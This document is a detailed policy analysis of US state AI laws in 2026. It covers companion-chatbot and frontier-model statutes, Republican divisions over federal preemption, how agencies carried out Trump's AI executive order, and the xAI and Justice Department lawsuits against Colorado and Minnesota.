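Sources disagree on how many Republican-led states passed companion-chatbot laws. Brennen counts eight with "companion-chatbot or similar laws", along with six Democratic-led states. For 2026, Tobey and colleagues also list six Democratic-led states but only four Republican-led ones: Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. Four is the better figure for laws that put a full set of duties on companion chatbots. Brennen also found that bills with Republican support were more likely to require strong age verification. This pattern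 hardly appears in the four enacted laws, since three require no age checks and Georgia's requires them only for sexual content. Democratic-led Colorado has a broader duty to estimate users' ages.

The main difference between the parties' chatbot laws is whether injured users can sue, as they can under Oregon's SB 1546, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Many of its duties resemble Idaho's, including a notice that the user is talking to AI, a suicide protocol, and a reminder to minors every three hours. It applies once an operator has "reason to believe" that the user is a minor, and operators must report each year how often they referred users to a crisis line. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so a family in Oregon can act even if the state does not. Georgia's potential penalties are far larger, but they depend on the attorney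 general bringing a case.

In 2026, Republican legislators allowed private lawsuits over fake therapists in Tennessee, sexual deepfakes in Tennessee and Utah, and blocked payments in Utah. New Hampshire's earlier chatbot law lets a child or parent claim at least $1,000 per violation, but only if the operator knowingly directed a message at the child with intent to encourage specified harms such as self-harm. None of the four chatbot laws of 2026 allows private suits, probably more because of the industry draft and the lobbying around it than because Republicans oppose such suits on principle.

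The gap is widest on frontier models. From January 1, 2027, Illinois's SB 315 will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours. It also requires yearly independent audits. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law's revenue and computing power thresholds match those in Nebraska's failed LB 1083. Nebraskans will be able to read the plans published under Illinois's law, but companies won't have to report incidents to Nebraska's attorney general, and the state won't be able to punish a company that breaks its plan.

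## How Republican leaders had divided by June 2026

Six months after Trump signed his order, Republicans disagreed more about who should regulate AI, and whether states had to wait for Congress, than about whether to regulate it. Many state legislators, several attorneys general and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida wanted states to keep passing safeguards. Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and Florida's House speaker, Daniel Perez, wanted a single national rule. Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating a deal between the two sides.

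The Associated Press reported on June 14 that Trump's order had not reduced the number of state AI bills, citing Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with members from industry, academia and civic groups. Gluck said Republicans had introduced some of the bills. The AP also found no sign that the administration had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money. Legislators had, however, retreated from broad bills, such as those holding developers accountable for bias, in favor of narrower ones.

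The report is stronger evidence that states kept passing AI laws than that Republicans did. Most of its examples came from states that Democrats control, though they included chatbot rules in Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska and content labels in Utah. It named Florida and Utah as Republican-led states that had held back. The only legislator it quoted directly was a Democrat, Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois. Fortune ran the story under a headline about Republican and Democratic lawmakers "doing it anyway". The headline on ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) fits the examples better because it says only that "some states" are forging ahead.

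### Florida: DeSantis against Perez

DeSantis announced his "AI Bill of Rights" in early December 2025, days before Trump signed the order. The Florida Senate voted 35 to 2 on March 4, 2026, to pass it as SB 482, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026*. The bill would have barred companion chatbot platforms from letting minors open accounts without a parent's consent. It would also have let parents read their children's conversations and limit their use.

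WLRN's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026) reports that the bill would have given a company 45 days to fix a violation. If the company failed to do so, or if the attorney general considered the violation too serious to allow that time, it could have faced a $50,000 fine. It might also have owed up to $10,000 to a minor to whom it recklessly gave access without parental consent. The Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa laws do not require parental consent, and their basic penalty is $1,000 per violation.

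The bill covered much more than chatbots for children. It would have given everyone a right to know whether they were talking to a machine and whether a political ad used AI. It would also have restricted unauthorized use of people's names and likenesses and barred state agencies from contracting with AI companies tied to countries such as China or Russia. It would have let parents keep their children from using AI tools at school, and elementary schools could have offered AI only under staff supervision, for translation or to help students with disabilities.

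Perez never allowed a House vote. The week of the Senate vote, he told reporters that he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). The administration had contacted him to discourage the bill, WLRN reported. DeSantis then added AI to the agenda of a special session on redrawing the state's congressional districts. When the session opened on April 28, the Senate passed the AI bill again, 37 to 1, and Perez again refused to take it up.

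Perez gave two reasons, the first of them procedural. *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him as saying that "there were no bills filed on these policies" before the session began. That explains little, because in March he had refused a bill that the Senate had already passed. His main reason was that AI policy belonged to the federal government. According to WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis' artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026), Perez shared DeSantis's wish to protect children but said the president had made clear that AI was a national security matter and "bigger than just one state". He expected Congress to act soon. In an earlier television interview, he had argued that nothing in the order directed states to "have 50 different proposals on artificial intelligence".

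The order could not take away states' power to legislate, however. The exemptions in its recommendation to Congress also cover the bill's provisions on chatbot accounts, its ban on certain state contracts, and its school rules to the extent that they protect children. Perez has a stronger case on political ads and people's likenesses, which the order does not list as exceptions. White House officials had told him what they wanted, but the text of the order did not require him to reject the whole bill.

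*Profile in Courage* (2026), a tribute to Perez by the advocacy group Taxpayers Protection Alliance, offers another defense, that the bill was "troublingly broad and vague". The bill was broad, but a narrower House bill also stalled. HB 1395, by Republican Alex Rizo, dealt with parental consent for certain chatbots and the sale of personal data, and Bloomberg Government reported that by March 11 it had sat in committee for almost two months. As speaker, Perez could have advanced that bill if his main objection was breadth.

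DeSantis focused his response on the technology companies. At a press conference in Jacksonville before the special session, he predicted that voters would ask House members, "Why are you siding with big tech against the people of this state?", according to Route Fifty's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting* (2026). After Perez's refusal, he wrote that it would be interesting to see Republicans campaign as "Big Tech enthusiasts". He also rejected the argument for waiting, noting that the federal government was not acting.

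Personal rivalry makes the case harder to interpret. The Washington Examiner's *DeSantis frustrated after state House speaker denies consideration of AI* (2026) explains that DeSantis and Perez had long competed for control of Florida politics. On the same day, Perez also blocked the governor's bill on vaccine exemptions, which was unrelated to the White House's AI policy. But rivalry can't be the whole explanation, because Sam Garrison, the Republican in line to become speaker after the 2026 elections, also wanted Washington to lead on AI.

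Republican Erin Grall, the only senator who voted no in April, thought the bill was too weak. She said it "weakens protections for parents" and lulled them into believing that the state was protecting their children. She also called it "despicable" that advertising for the bill, which DeSantis had shared, portrayed its opponents as sympathizers of Jeffrey Epstein.

The Legislature approved a separate measure in the regular session that makes companies building very large data centers pay for their own electric and water service. There is no sign that the Legislature passed the AI Bill of Rights later in the year. On September 8, Attorney General James Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products people use to commit crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026).

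### Legislators and attorneys general who wanted state safeguards

Before Trump signed the order, Brandon Guffey, a Republican state representative from South Carolina, and Liz Larson, a Democratic state senator from South Dakota, wrote a letter asking Congress not to curtail state AI laws, and 280 state legislators from both parties signed it. In the Stateline article *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump's efforts to stop them* (2025), Guffey said he agreed on "not overregulating" but did not believe Washington could take away "my right to protect my constituents". He thought the law should treat AI as a product, so that a state could have a dangerous chatbot recalled and fixed like other unsafe goods.

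On March 3, 2026, after the White House memo against Utah's frontier model bill, 51 state legislators, all Republicans, sent Trump a letter. They praised his administration's AI plans and then asked it to "discontinue efforts to block state AI laws" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). MLex's *US state Republican lawmakers urge White House not to block AI laws* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, organized the letter, so it is not evidence of a spontaneous revolt. Thirteen signers came from Ohio, two from Utah and two from Tennessee. None came from Florida, Nebraska, Missouri or Louisiana, the other states where the White House is known to have intervened by late April. However, some of that pressure came after the letter, and legislators who were still negotiating over a bill had reasons not to sign.

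One of the Ohio signers, Thad Claggett, was rewriting his bill to deny AI legal personhood. He told Axios that he would ask the White House for its views once the bill was ready, and that meanwhile "we're going to continue to work".

Attorneys general had made a similar case in late November 2025, when 36 of them, from states, territories and the District of Columbia, signed a letter opposing a ban on state AI laws that Republicans in Congress were considering for the annual defense bill. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that New York's Letitia James, a Democrat, led the effort with colleagues from North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire. Two of the four leaders therefore came from Republican-led states. Idaho's Raúl Labrador, a Republican, also signed. In his office's *Attorney General Labrador Pushes Back Against Federal Overreach*, he objected to Washington "telling a state what it can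 and cannot do" to protect its residents, as long as the state respects the Constitution.

According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, the letter's signers wanted Congress to work with states on federal regulation instead of imposing a blanket ban. They cited existing state laws, including those against algorithmic rent-setting and spam calls, which a broad ban could have overridden even though they had little to do with building AI models.

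Other Republicans saw no need to choose a side. Jeff Ehlers, who co-chaired an Idaho legislative committee on AI, thought the order was aimed at states like Colorado and hoped federal officials "won't come after Idaho", according to the Idaho Statesman's *Trump signed an order blocking 'onerous' AI laws*. Giovanni Capriglione, the sponsor of Texas's 2025 AI law, likewise thought his law was consistent with White House policy. He preferred bans on things that "we absolutely do not want artificial intelligence to do" to rules based on what AI "could theoretically do". By that distinction, a ban on AI-generated sexual images of children is easier to accept than a frontier model bill, which deals with disasters that have not happened.

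### Blackburn's bargain

In 2025 Blackburn helped defeat Cruz's moratorium. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, she argued that Congress could not stop states from protecting people until it had passed protections of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. That bill would require online platforms to take care not to harm children and to give children the strictest protections by default.

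By March 2026 she was asking Congress to turn the White House's policy framework into law, and in June she was leading talks with the White House on a package that would preempt some state AI laws. The package would include the online safety bill, age checks and protection against unauthorized AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. Her spokesperson told Axios that the package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". Her role had changed more than her principles, because she had always objected to removing state protections without replacing them.

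Whether the bargain honored that principle depended on how many state laws it displaced. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that White House staff briefed conservative child safety groups on a five-point outline that June. Sources familiar with the meeting said the outline would preempt state laws that conflicted with the package, as well as a wider set of children's laws, including social media age checks, parental consent rules and "state GUARD Acts". The proposed federal GUARD Act aims to protect minors from chatbots, so "state GUARD Acts" might have included some of the chatbot laws that Republican governors had just signed. A White House official called the meeting preliminary and said the administration had no position on the proposals.

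Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Mitchell that some White House officials still wanted a "maximalist approach". He thought a federal law should displace state rules only on subjects where it provides its own protections, which is a reasonable reading of Blackburn's original position. A package that removed state chatbot rules without adding federal ones would fail that test. Another advocate was worried because Meta had reportedly dropped its opposition to the online safety bill. One conservative leader feared that Republicans would let Democrats present themselves as the "pro-family" party in the midterms.

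### The case for one national rule

Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of fifty state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). When he signed the order in December, he said that Chinese President Xi Jinping had no comparable restraints and that American companies could not "go to 50 different sources" for approval. Cruz had pursued the same aim in the Senate through the 2025 moratorium.

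None of the main AI laws that Republican-led states enacted in 2026 requires a company to get state approval before releasing a model. Requiring hourly reminders that a chatbot is not human, or requiring doctors to tell patients about AI transcription tools, has no obvious effect on the race to build better models. The China argument applies more directly to frontier model bills, which would have taken up the time of the companies doing the most advanced work. But even Nebraska's bill would have let developers write their own safety standards. An opponent who claimed that it endangered the country's lead would have to show that publishing plans and reporting incidents slows research substantially. The White House's one-sentence memo on Utah's similar bill contained no such evidence. The China argument would be much stronger against a state law that required permission for each release or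 dictated how to train a model.

Conflicting rules are a more serious worry. Companies must compare each state's definitions of a minor, an operator and a chatbot, which is hardest for small firms with few lawyers. But different laws do not always conflict. A chatbot operator that gives minors a notice at the start of each session and every hour, as Georgia requires, also meets the three-hour rule in Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa. Google was among the companies calling for a national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws, yet it supported the Idaho and Nebraska bills, whose nearly identical text gave it much of the consistency it wanted.

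Rules for frontier AI had also begun to converge without Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) said that California, New York and Illinois had created "essentially a national framework". This partly answers the complaint about fifty different sets of rules, but it should trouble Republicans because Democrats control all three states. If Republican-led states stay out while Congress does nothing, companies will follow rules that Democrats wrote, and Republican legislators outside those three capitols will have had little influence over them.

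Guffey was right about the president's authority over states but wrong about that of Congress, which can generally override state rules on a product sold across the country. David Sacks relied on federal power over interstate commerce, but states regulate such commerce too. "They do it all the time," John Bergmayer of the nonprofit Public Knowledge said in The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). The March 3 letter makes a sounder argument because it treats federalism as a matter of policy, in which states can try different rules and Congress can learn from the results. A national rule written without that experience may lock in mistakes everywhere, though Trump's supporters could reply that experiments by fifty states cost companies money.

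The case for waiting is weak mainly because Congress had produced so little. It had rejected preemption twice in 2025. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws on the development of certain AI models for three years. Levy reported that key members of both parties criticized it harshly. A coalition of state lawmakers also wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, concluded that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. Perez's "soon" was therefore optimistic. The wait could be long, as it had already been for child safety legislation. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety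 Act in July 2024, but House Republican leaders let it die.

Most Republicans who defended state laws were willing to accept a federal standard eventually. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed, said of one, "I support it". The March 3 signers offered to help make rules consistent. Republicans disagreed about what states could do until Congress acted, and how much state law a federal law should then override.

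### Votes in Republican-led states and in Illinois

Nebraska and Iowa passed their chatbot laws without a no vote, although Idaho's bill drew a dozen no votes in each chamber. These votes show wide agreement among Republicans that chatbots need some rules, especially for children. They are poor evidence of support for AI regulation in general, because legislators had often narrowed or shelved more contentious proposals before they came to a vote. MultiState observed that states were turning to companion chatbot regulation as "a safer path forward" under the order.

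Illinois's SB 315, the frontier model law with yearly independent audits, is a better test. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21 and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Democrats held 40 of the 59 Senate seats and 78 of the 118 House seats, so at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives must have voted for it. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it on July 6.

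The Republican leaders of both chambers, John Curran in the Senate and Tony McCombie in the House, became co-sponsors of the bill. Sue Rezin was the only Republican senator to co-sponsor it before the Senate vote. Seven more, including Curran, joined afterward, when its success was no longer in doubt. Curran had already shown support in committee, however. Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026) shows that on May 20 he, Rezin and the two other Republicans on the Executive Committee voted for an amendment to the bill, which the committee recommended 13 to 0. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, continued to object to the bill's audit requirement, according to Capitol News Illinois.

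The Illinois Republicans who voted for the bill were willing to support stricter frontier rules than the ones the White House had stopped in Utah and Tennessee. But their choice was easier than that of a speaker or governor in a Republican-led state, who had more to lose from defying Trump. As a minority, they could not have blocked the bill, and they did not control the state's agenda or answer for its budget. Their vote and the early unanimous committee votes in Utah and Tennessee are evidence against the idea that Republicans reject frontier rules on principle. The Illinois vote does not show, however, that a Republican majority would pass such a law over the president's objection.

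### Polls of Republican voters

Politicians who defended state regulation often said that voters agreed with them, but the polls they could cite were weak evidence. NPR reported in March that Vanderbilt University polling had found more Republicans than Democrats in favor of regulating AI. NPR did not give the sample or the wording of the question. "Regulating AI" could mean anything from punishing deepfakes to licensing models, and people who favor it may want Congress to do it rather than the states.

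An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) cited Institute for Family Studies polling of Trump voters in Utah to argue that the White House was overriding "the will of the people" on Fiefia's bill. The institute was campaigning against broad preemption, so its results need more scrutiny than an independent survey's. Mitchell cites a poll by the firm Cygnal for another conservative group, the American Principles Project, in which 83 percent of Americans supported age checks in app stores and 81 percent on pornography sites. Those figures are not specific to Republicans, and neither question was about AI. It would be useful to ask Republican voters whether their state should regulate AI companies before Congress does, and whether they would still want that if Trump opposed it or the state might lose broadband money.

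## How far federal agencies carried out the order

By early December 2026, almost a year after Trump signed Executive Order 14365, federal agencies had carried out only part of it. The Justice Department had created the AI Litigation Task Force and filed papers in two lawsuits over state AI laws, neither in a Republican-led state. The FTC had proposed its policy statement but not adopted it. The Commerce Department had apparently not published its list of "onerous" state laws. Both the threat to broadband money and the FCC's deadline depend on that list.

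| Instruction | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice: create the AI Litigation Task Force | January 10 | Done on January 9 |
| Commerce: list onerous state AI laws | March 11 | No reliable report of publication |
| Commerce: issue a notice on BEAD non-deployment funds | March 11 | No reliable report of publication |
| All agencies: review discretionary grants | None | No known case of a grant withheld over an AI law |
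| FCC: open a proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Deadline not running without the list |
| FTC: issue a statement on deception | March 11 | Proposed on July 1, still not final in late November |
| White House advisers: draft a law for Congress | None | Framework of recommendations published on March 20 |

### The Commerce list, the broadband money and the FCC

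A June 22 paper from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, reports that only the Justice Department met its deadline. By then, Commerce had published neither the list nor the broadband notice. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* claims that the list came out on March 11 and named Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53. This is almost certainly wrong, because the foundation reported no list more than three months after that date, and states were still waiting for the broadband guidance on April 1. There is no sign that Commerce published either document between June and early December.

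No Republican-led state is therefore known to be on the list. Observers expected it to name laws from states where Democrats hold power. In March, S&P Global reported predictions that Commerce would name Colorado's act and Illinois's biometric data law. It also reported on a letter from two members of Congress that added New York's RAISE Act. Just after the order was signed, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) wrote that it was unclear whether the companion chatbot laws of California and New York would be listed.

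Without a list, Commerce has no official finding that would make a state ineligible for BEAD non-deployment funds. In June, the Associated Press found no sign that the administration had withheld money over an AI law, and no later case is known. Gibson Dunn had doubted that agencies could lawfully withhold much other grant money, because they have to distribute it by criteria Congress wrote, and those criteria rarely concern AI.

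The delay helped the White House in some ways. Legislators in Missouri and Louisiana gave in to the threat while it was still undefined, and states that wanted to fight it had no federal decision to challenge in court.

The order's instruction to the FCC depends on the same list. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on November 29, lists the year's main attempts to override state AI laws: an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. An FCC standard is not among them. If the agency adopted one, *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) would be an obstacle. In that case, the FCC had given up its authority to impose "net neutrality" rules on internet providers and then tried to stop states from imposing their own. A federal appeals court held that the agency could not preempt state law where it had no power to regulate.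 The FCC has never claimed jurisdiction over AI providers, so it would be in a similar position.

### Colorado

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force in an internal memo on January 9. According to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*, the task force was to consult David Sacks on which laws to challenge. Its members would come from the offices of the deputy and associate attorneys general, the Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office. Three months later, a company challenged a state AI law in court before the task force had done so.

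The target was SB24-205, the 2024 Colorado act that Trump's order had singled out. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. The act would have required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Both developers and the businesses using the systems would also have had to make disclosures and reports. The act was meant to cover decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring.

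xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, filed suit on April 9. PPC Land (2026) lists four constitutional claims: free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The free speech claim treats what a model produces as its developer's speech. If a developer must change that output to avoid unequal results, the argument runs, the state is dictating what it says. In its complaint, xAI (2026) accused Colorado of enforcing an "orthodoxy on controversial topics" and quoted *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision on social media, about the danger of letting governments change private speech.

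The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24 with its own complaint, which relied only on equal protection. Its main argument, quoted by the law firm Proskauer, was that the state is compelling companies to discriminate, because a company that must prevent unequal outcomes between groups will have to use race, sex and religion "when building and using" its model. Its other argument was that an exemption for systems designed to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination" authorized discrimination outright.

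The argument about the exemption was the stronger of the two, since the Supreme Court had sharply limited racial preferences in university admissions in 2023. The argument about unequal outcomes is too broad. A developer needs data on race or sex to test for disparities, but it can often reduce them without giving the model that data, for example by removing a postcode that doesn't help predict job performance. Federal employment law has also restricted practices with unjustified unequal effects for decades, and the department's reasoning would make much of that law suspect.

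The department did not use the legal theory that the order lists first. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, noted that its complaint made no argument about effects on other states and that its press statement did not mention the Task Force. The statement quoted the heads of the Civil Rights Division and the Civil Division (Justice Department, 2026). Of those two divisions, Bondi's memo named only the Civil Division. The Task Force may well have worked on the case, but the department did not publicly credit it.

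On the day the department intervened, all three parties asked the court to suspend the case because Colorado's legislature might replace the act before its session ended in mid-May. The state promised not to enforce either the old act or a new one until it had finished writing rules, according to StateScoop. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on April 27. His order also protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). xAI would have 28 days from the adoption of new rules or a new law to make that request or amend its complaint, HR Dive (2026) reported.

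Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. Companies must comply from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The new law mostly requires businesses to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job, a home or a loan. EPIC, the privacy group behind one of the stricter model chatbot bills, objected that it drops "many important safety and testing requirements". No court had ruled on either complaint before Colorado replaced the law.

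Colorado was already heading toward a weaker law without the suits, so calling this a victory for the lawsuit would give the White House too much credit. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act in 2024 and later urged legislators to revise it, and they had already postponed it once to allow time for changes. The state's promise not to enforce the act also removed much of the urgency. The suits probably did help legislators who wanted a weaker law.

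On June 14, Levy wrote in the Associated Press report that the White House had given no indication of "going to court against a state's AI law". But the Justice Department had done so seven weeks earlier, when it joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called this the department's first intervention in a case against state AI rules. The AP report was right about the money, but its statement about going to court was wrong in the ordinary sense of the words. The statement is defensible only in the narrow sense that the government had not started a lawsuit of its own.

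### Minnesota

The department's next filing concerned a Minnesota law that is closer to what Republican-led states have passed. The law, HF 1606, bars companies from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that the original did not show. Legislators passed it by a combined 197 votes to 1, and Governor Tim Walz, a Democrat, signed it in May. Penalties run up to $500,000, and victims can sue.

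xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts protected speech. The Justice Department filed a statement of interest on August 18, a document in which the government gives its views without becoming a party. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reports that it took no position on whether the judge should suspend the law. It argued that Minnesota went further than federal law, and, as Gizmodo added, warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back the industry.

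This is the clearest test so far of Sacks's spoken promise to leave child safety laws alone, and it casts doubt on that promise. Minnesota said it had acted against a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material made with products like xAI's image generator. The administration can say this was never just a child safety law, because it also protects adults, but a state relying on the promise would have expected the federal government to stay out.

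On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's AI nudification ban. He relied mainly on xAI's delay of almost three months after the law was signed and did not discuss whether the company's free speech claim was likely to succeed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported.

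Nebraska and Iowa are in the same circuit, so the eventual decision will bind federal trial judges in both states. Until the court explains its order, though, those judges can take little guidance from it. The order does not show that the appeals judges accepted, or even considered, the Justice Department's view of state AI laws.

In November the department formed another task force, this one to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes it as the department's main link to a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force. The task force's stated focus is misuse of AI rather than state legislation.

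### The FTC's proposed statement

On July 1, almost four months after its deadline, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI accuracy. The FTC argues that federal law implicitly overrides a state law like Colorado's wherever that law "conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast).

Suppose, for example, that a developer adjusts how its model ranks job applicants because state law forbids unequal results between groups. Under the order's theory, the unadjusted ranking was the truthful one, so a developer that sells the adjusted ranking as accurate is deceiving its customers, which the FTC Act forbids. Since the developer cannot obey both laws, the federal one prevails.

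The argument relies heavily on the assumption that a model's answer is accurate before any adjustment. A model trained on a company's past hiring decisions may repeat its managers' mistakes, in which case an adjusted ranking could predict job performance better than the original.

EPIC objected in comments filed on July 31 that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law." That is true of this document, because a policy statement, unlike some FTC regulations, cannot displace state law. The commission could answer that it claims no such power and is only describing a conflict that the FTC Act itself creates. That would answer EPIC's objection but make the statement much less important, because judges would decide for themselves whether the conflict exists. Since 2024, the Supreme Court has told them not to defer to an agency's reading of a statute just because the text is ambiguous.

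The proposed statement's main example was a Colorado law that the state had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in July in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. A requirement to tell loan applicants that AI was involved does not force anyone to alter an output. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed, and neither the statement nor the Task Force had led to a court ruling.

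### Would the same arguments work against Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa?

The Justice Department has made only one claim against a state AI law in a complaint of its own, that the law violates equal protection. An equal protection claim would fail against the three chatbot laws because they require companies to treat users differently by age, and courts uphold age distinctions that have any rational basis.

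The interstate commerce argument is not much stronger. The three laws treat local and outside companies alike, so a challenger would have to rely on the *Pike* test, under which a court weighs the burden on commerce against the benefit to children. An operator can show a notice every three hours in Idaho and leave its product unchanged elsewhere, and the nearly identical wording of the three statutes further lowers the cost of compliance. The pork producers who lost in the Supreme Court in 2023 had a stronger complaint, because California's rules affected how they raised pigs in other states.

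A conflict with the FTC Act is even harder to find. The three laws prevent deception by requiring operators to disclose that a chatbot is not human and forbidding them from deliberately claiming that it provides professional mental health care. The limits on content create no conflict either, because refusing to send a minor an explicit image does not deceive the minor.

Free speech is the serious risk, and the risk varies by clause. The AI notice is the safest part. Since *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court has allowed governments to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures about a business's services, provided they aren't unduly burdensome. xAI complained in Colorado that it was being made to take sides on controversial topics, but nobody disputes that a chatbot is a machine, which is what the notice discloses.

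Idaho is in the Ninth Circuit, which in 2024 blocked part of a California law on the design of online services for children. That part required companies to report on how their services might expose children to harmful content, and the court objected that the state was forcing companies to give opinions and act as its censors. Idaho's chatbot law requires no such reports. The child safety plans in Nebraska's failed frontier model bill would have been more open to that objection. In 2025, the same circuit let California keep most of its limits on personalized feeds for minors. That ruling makes the ban on unpredictable rewards easier to defend, because the ban also regulates a product's design.

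The limits on what a chatbot may tell a child are more exposed. Two Supreme Court decisions point in different directions:

- In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. A state may not put a new kind of speech off limits to children merely because legislators think it harmful.
- In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld the Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, because states may keep minors away from sexual material that is obscene for them.

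The rules on explicit images resemble the law in *Paxton*. But a chatbot that plays an innocent romance with a 16-year-old, or says it will be lonely tonight, produces nothing obscene, and a company challenging limits on such conversations would cite *Brown*. The states could reply that a chatbot's output is not protected speech. A federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as speech in May 2025, early in a suit against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, but that was one trial judge's provisional view. A better argument would be that the states are regulating a machine that misleads children into thinking it has feelings, which the Court did not have to consider in *Brown*.

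Iowa's law is at the greatest risk. If its clause on romantic statements covers adults, as a literal reading suggests, the state is restricting lawful fiction that adults have chosen, and *Paxton* would be little help in defending it. A judge could avoid the problem by reading the clause as limited to minors, and Iowa's attorney general would be wise to propose that reading in the rules the office must write.

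Even a company with a good objection to one clause would struggle to get a whole statute struck down. In *Moody*, the decision xAI quoted against Colorado, the Supreme Court also held that a challenger attacking a law on its face must weigh its unconstitutional applications against all its lawful ones. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office relied on that part of the decision in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026). A court in Idaho, Nebraska or Iowa would more likely block the romance clause for some users and leave the notices and suicide protocols in force.

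Withholding money remains the easiest threat to carry out, because Commerce can list a law without first persuading a judge. None of the three statutes requires a model to alter truthful outputs, and a plain AI notice doesn't fit the order's other required category, disclosures that violate the Constitution. But those categories are only a minimum, so Commerce could list other laws. If it listed California's companion chatbot law, it would have trouble giving a nonpolitical reason for leaving out Idaho's. It could also exempt all such laws as child safety measures. A listed state could make the legal arguments against the BEAD condition that McGrail set out, but it would face the same prospect of waiting years for its money.

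### Challenges to Republican-led states' laws

No known lawsuit challenges a 2026 AI law from a Republican-led state, but that is little evidence that the laws are valid. The chatbot laws of Idaho, Nebraska, Iowa and Georgia do not apply until July 1, 2027, and companies often sue shortly before a law takes effect, as xAI did in Colorado and Minnesota. The Justice Department has so far gone to court only after a private company did, and the companies with the most at stake have less reason to challenge Idaho's or Nebraska's law. Google, for example, spoke in favor of both bills.

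Companies that delay challenging the Nebraska and Iowa laws could find it harder to get an injunction. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit let Minnesota keep enforcing a ban on election deepfakes because the challenger, a Republican legislator, had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). A company that waited until just before the Nebraska or Iowa law took effect would be asking about 14 months after the governor signed it. The company could respond that the law had not yet harmed anyone, and xAI's success in October suggests that courts do not always deny such requests because of delay.

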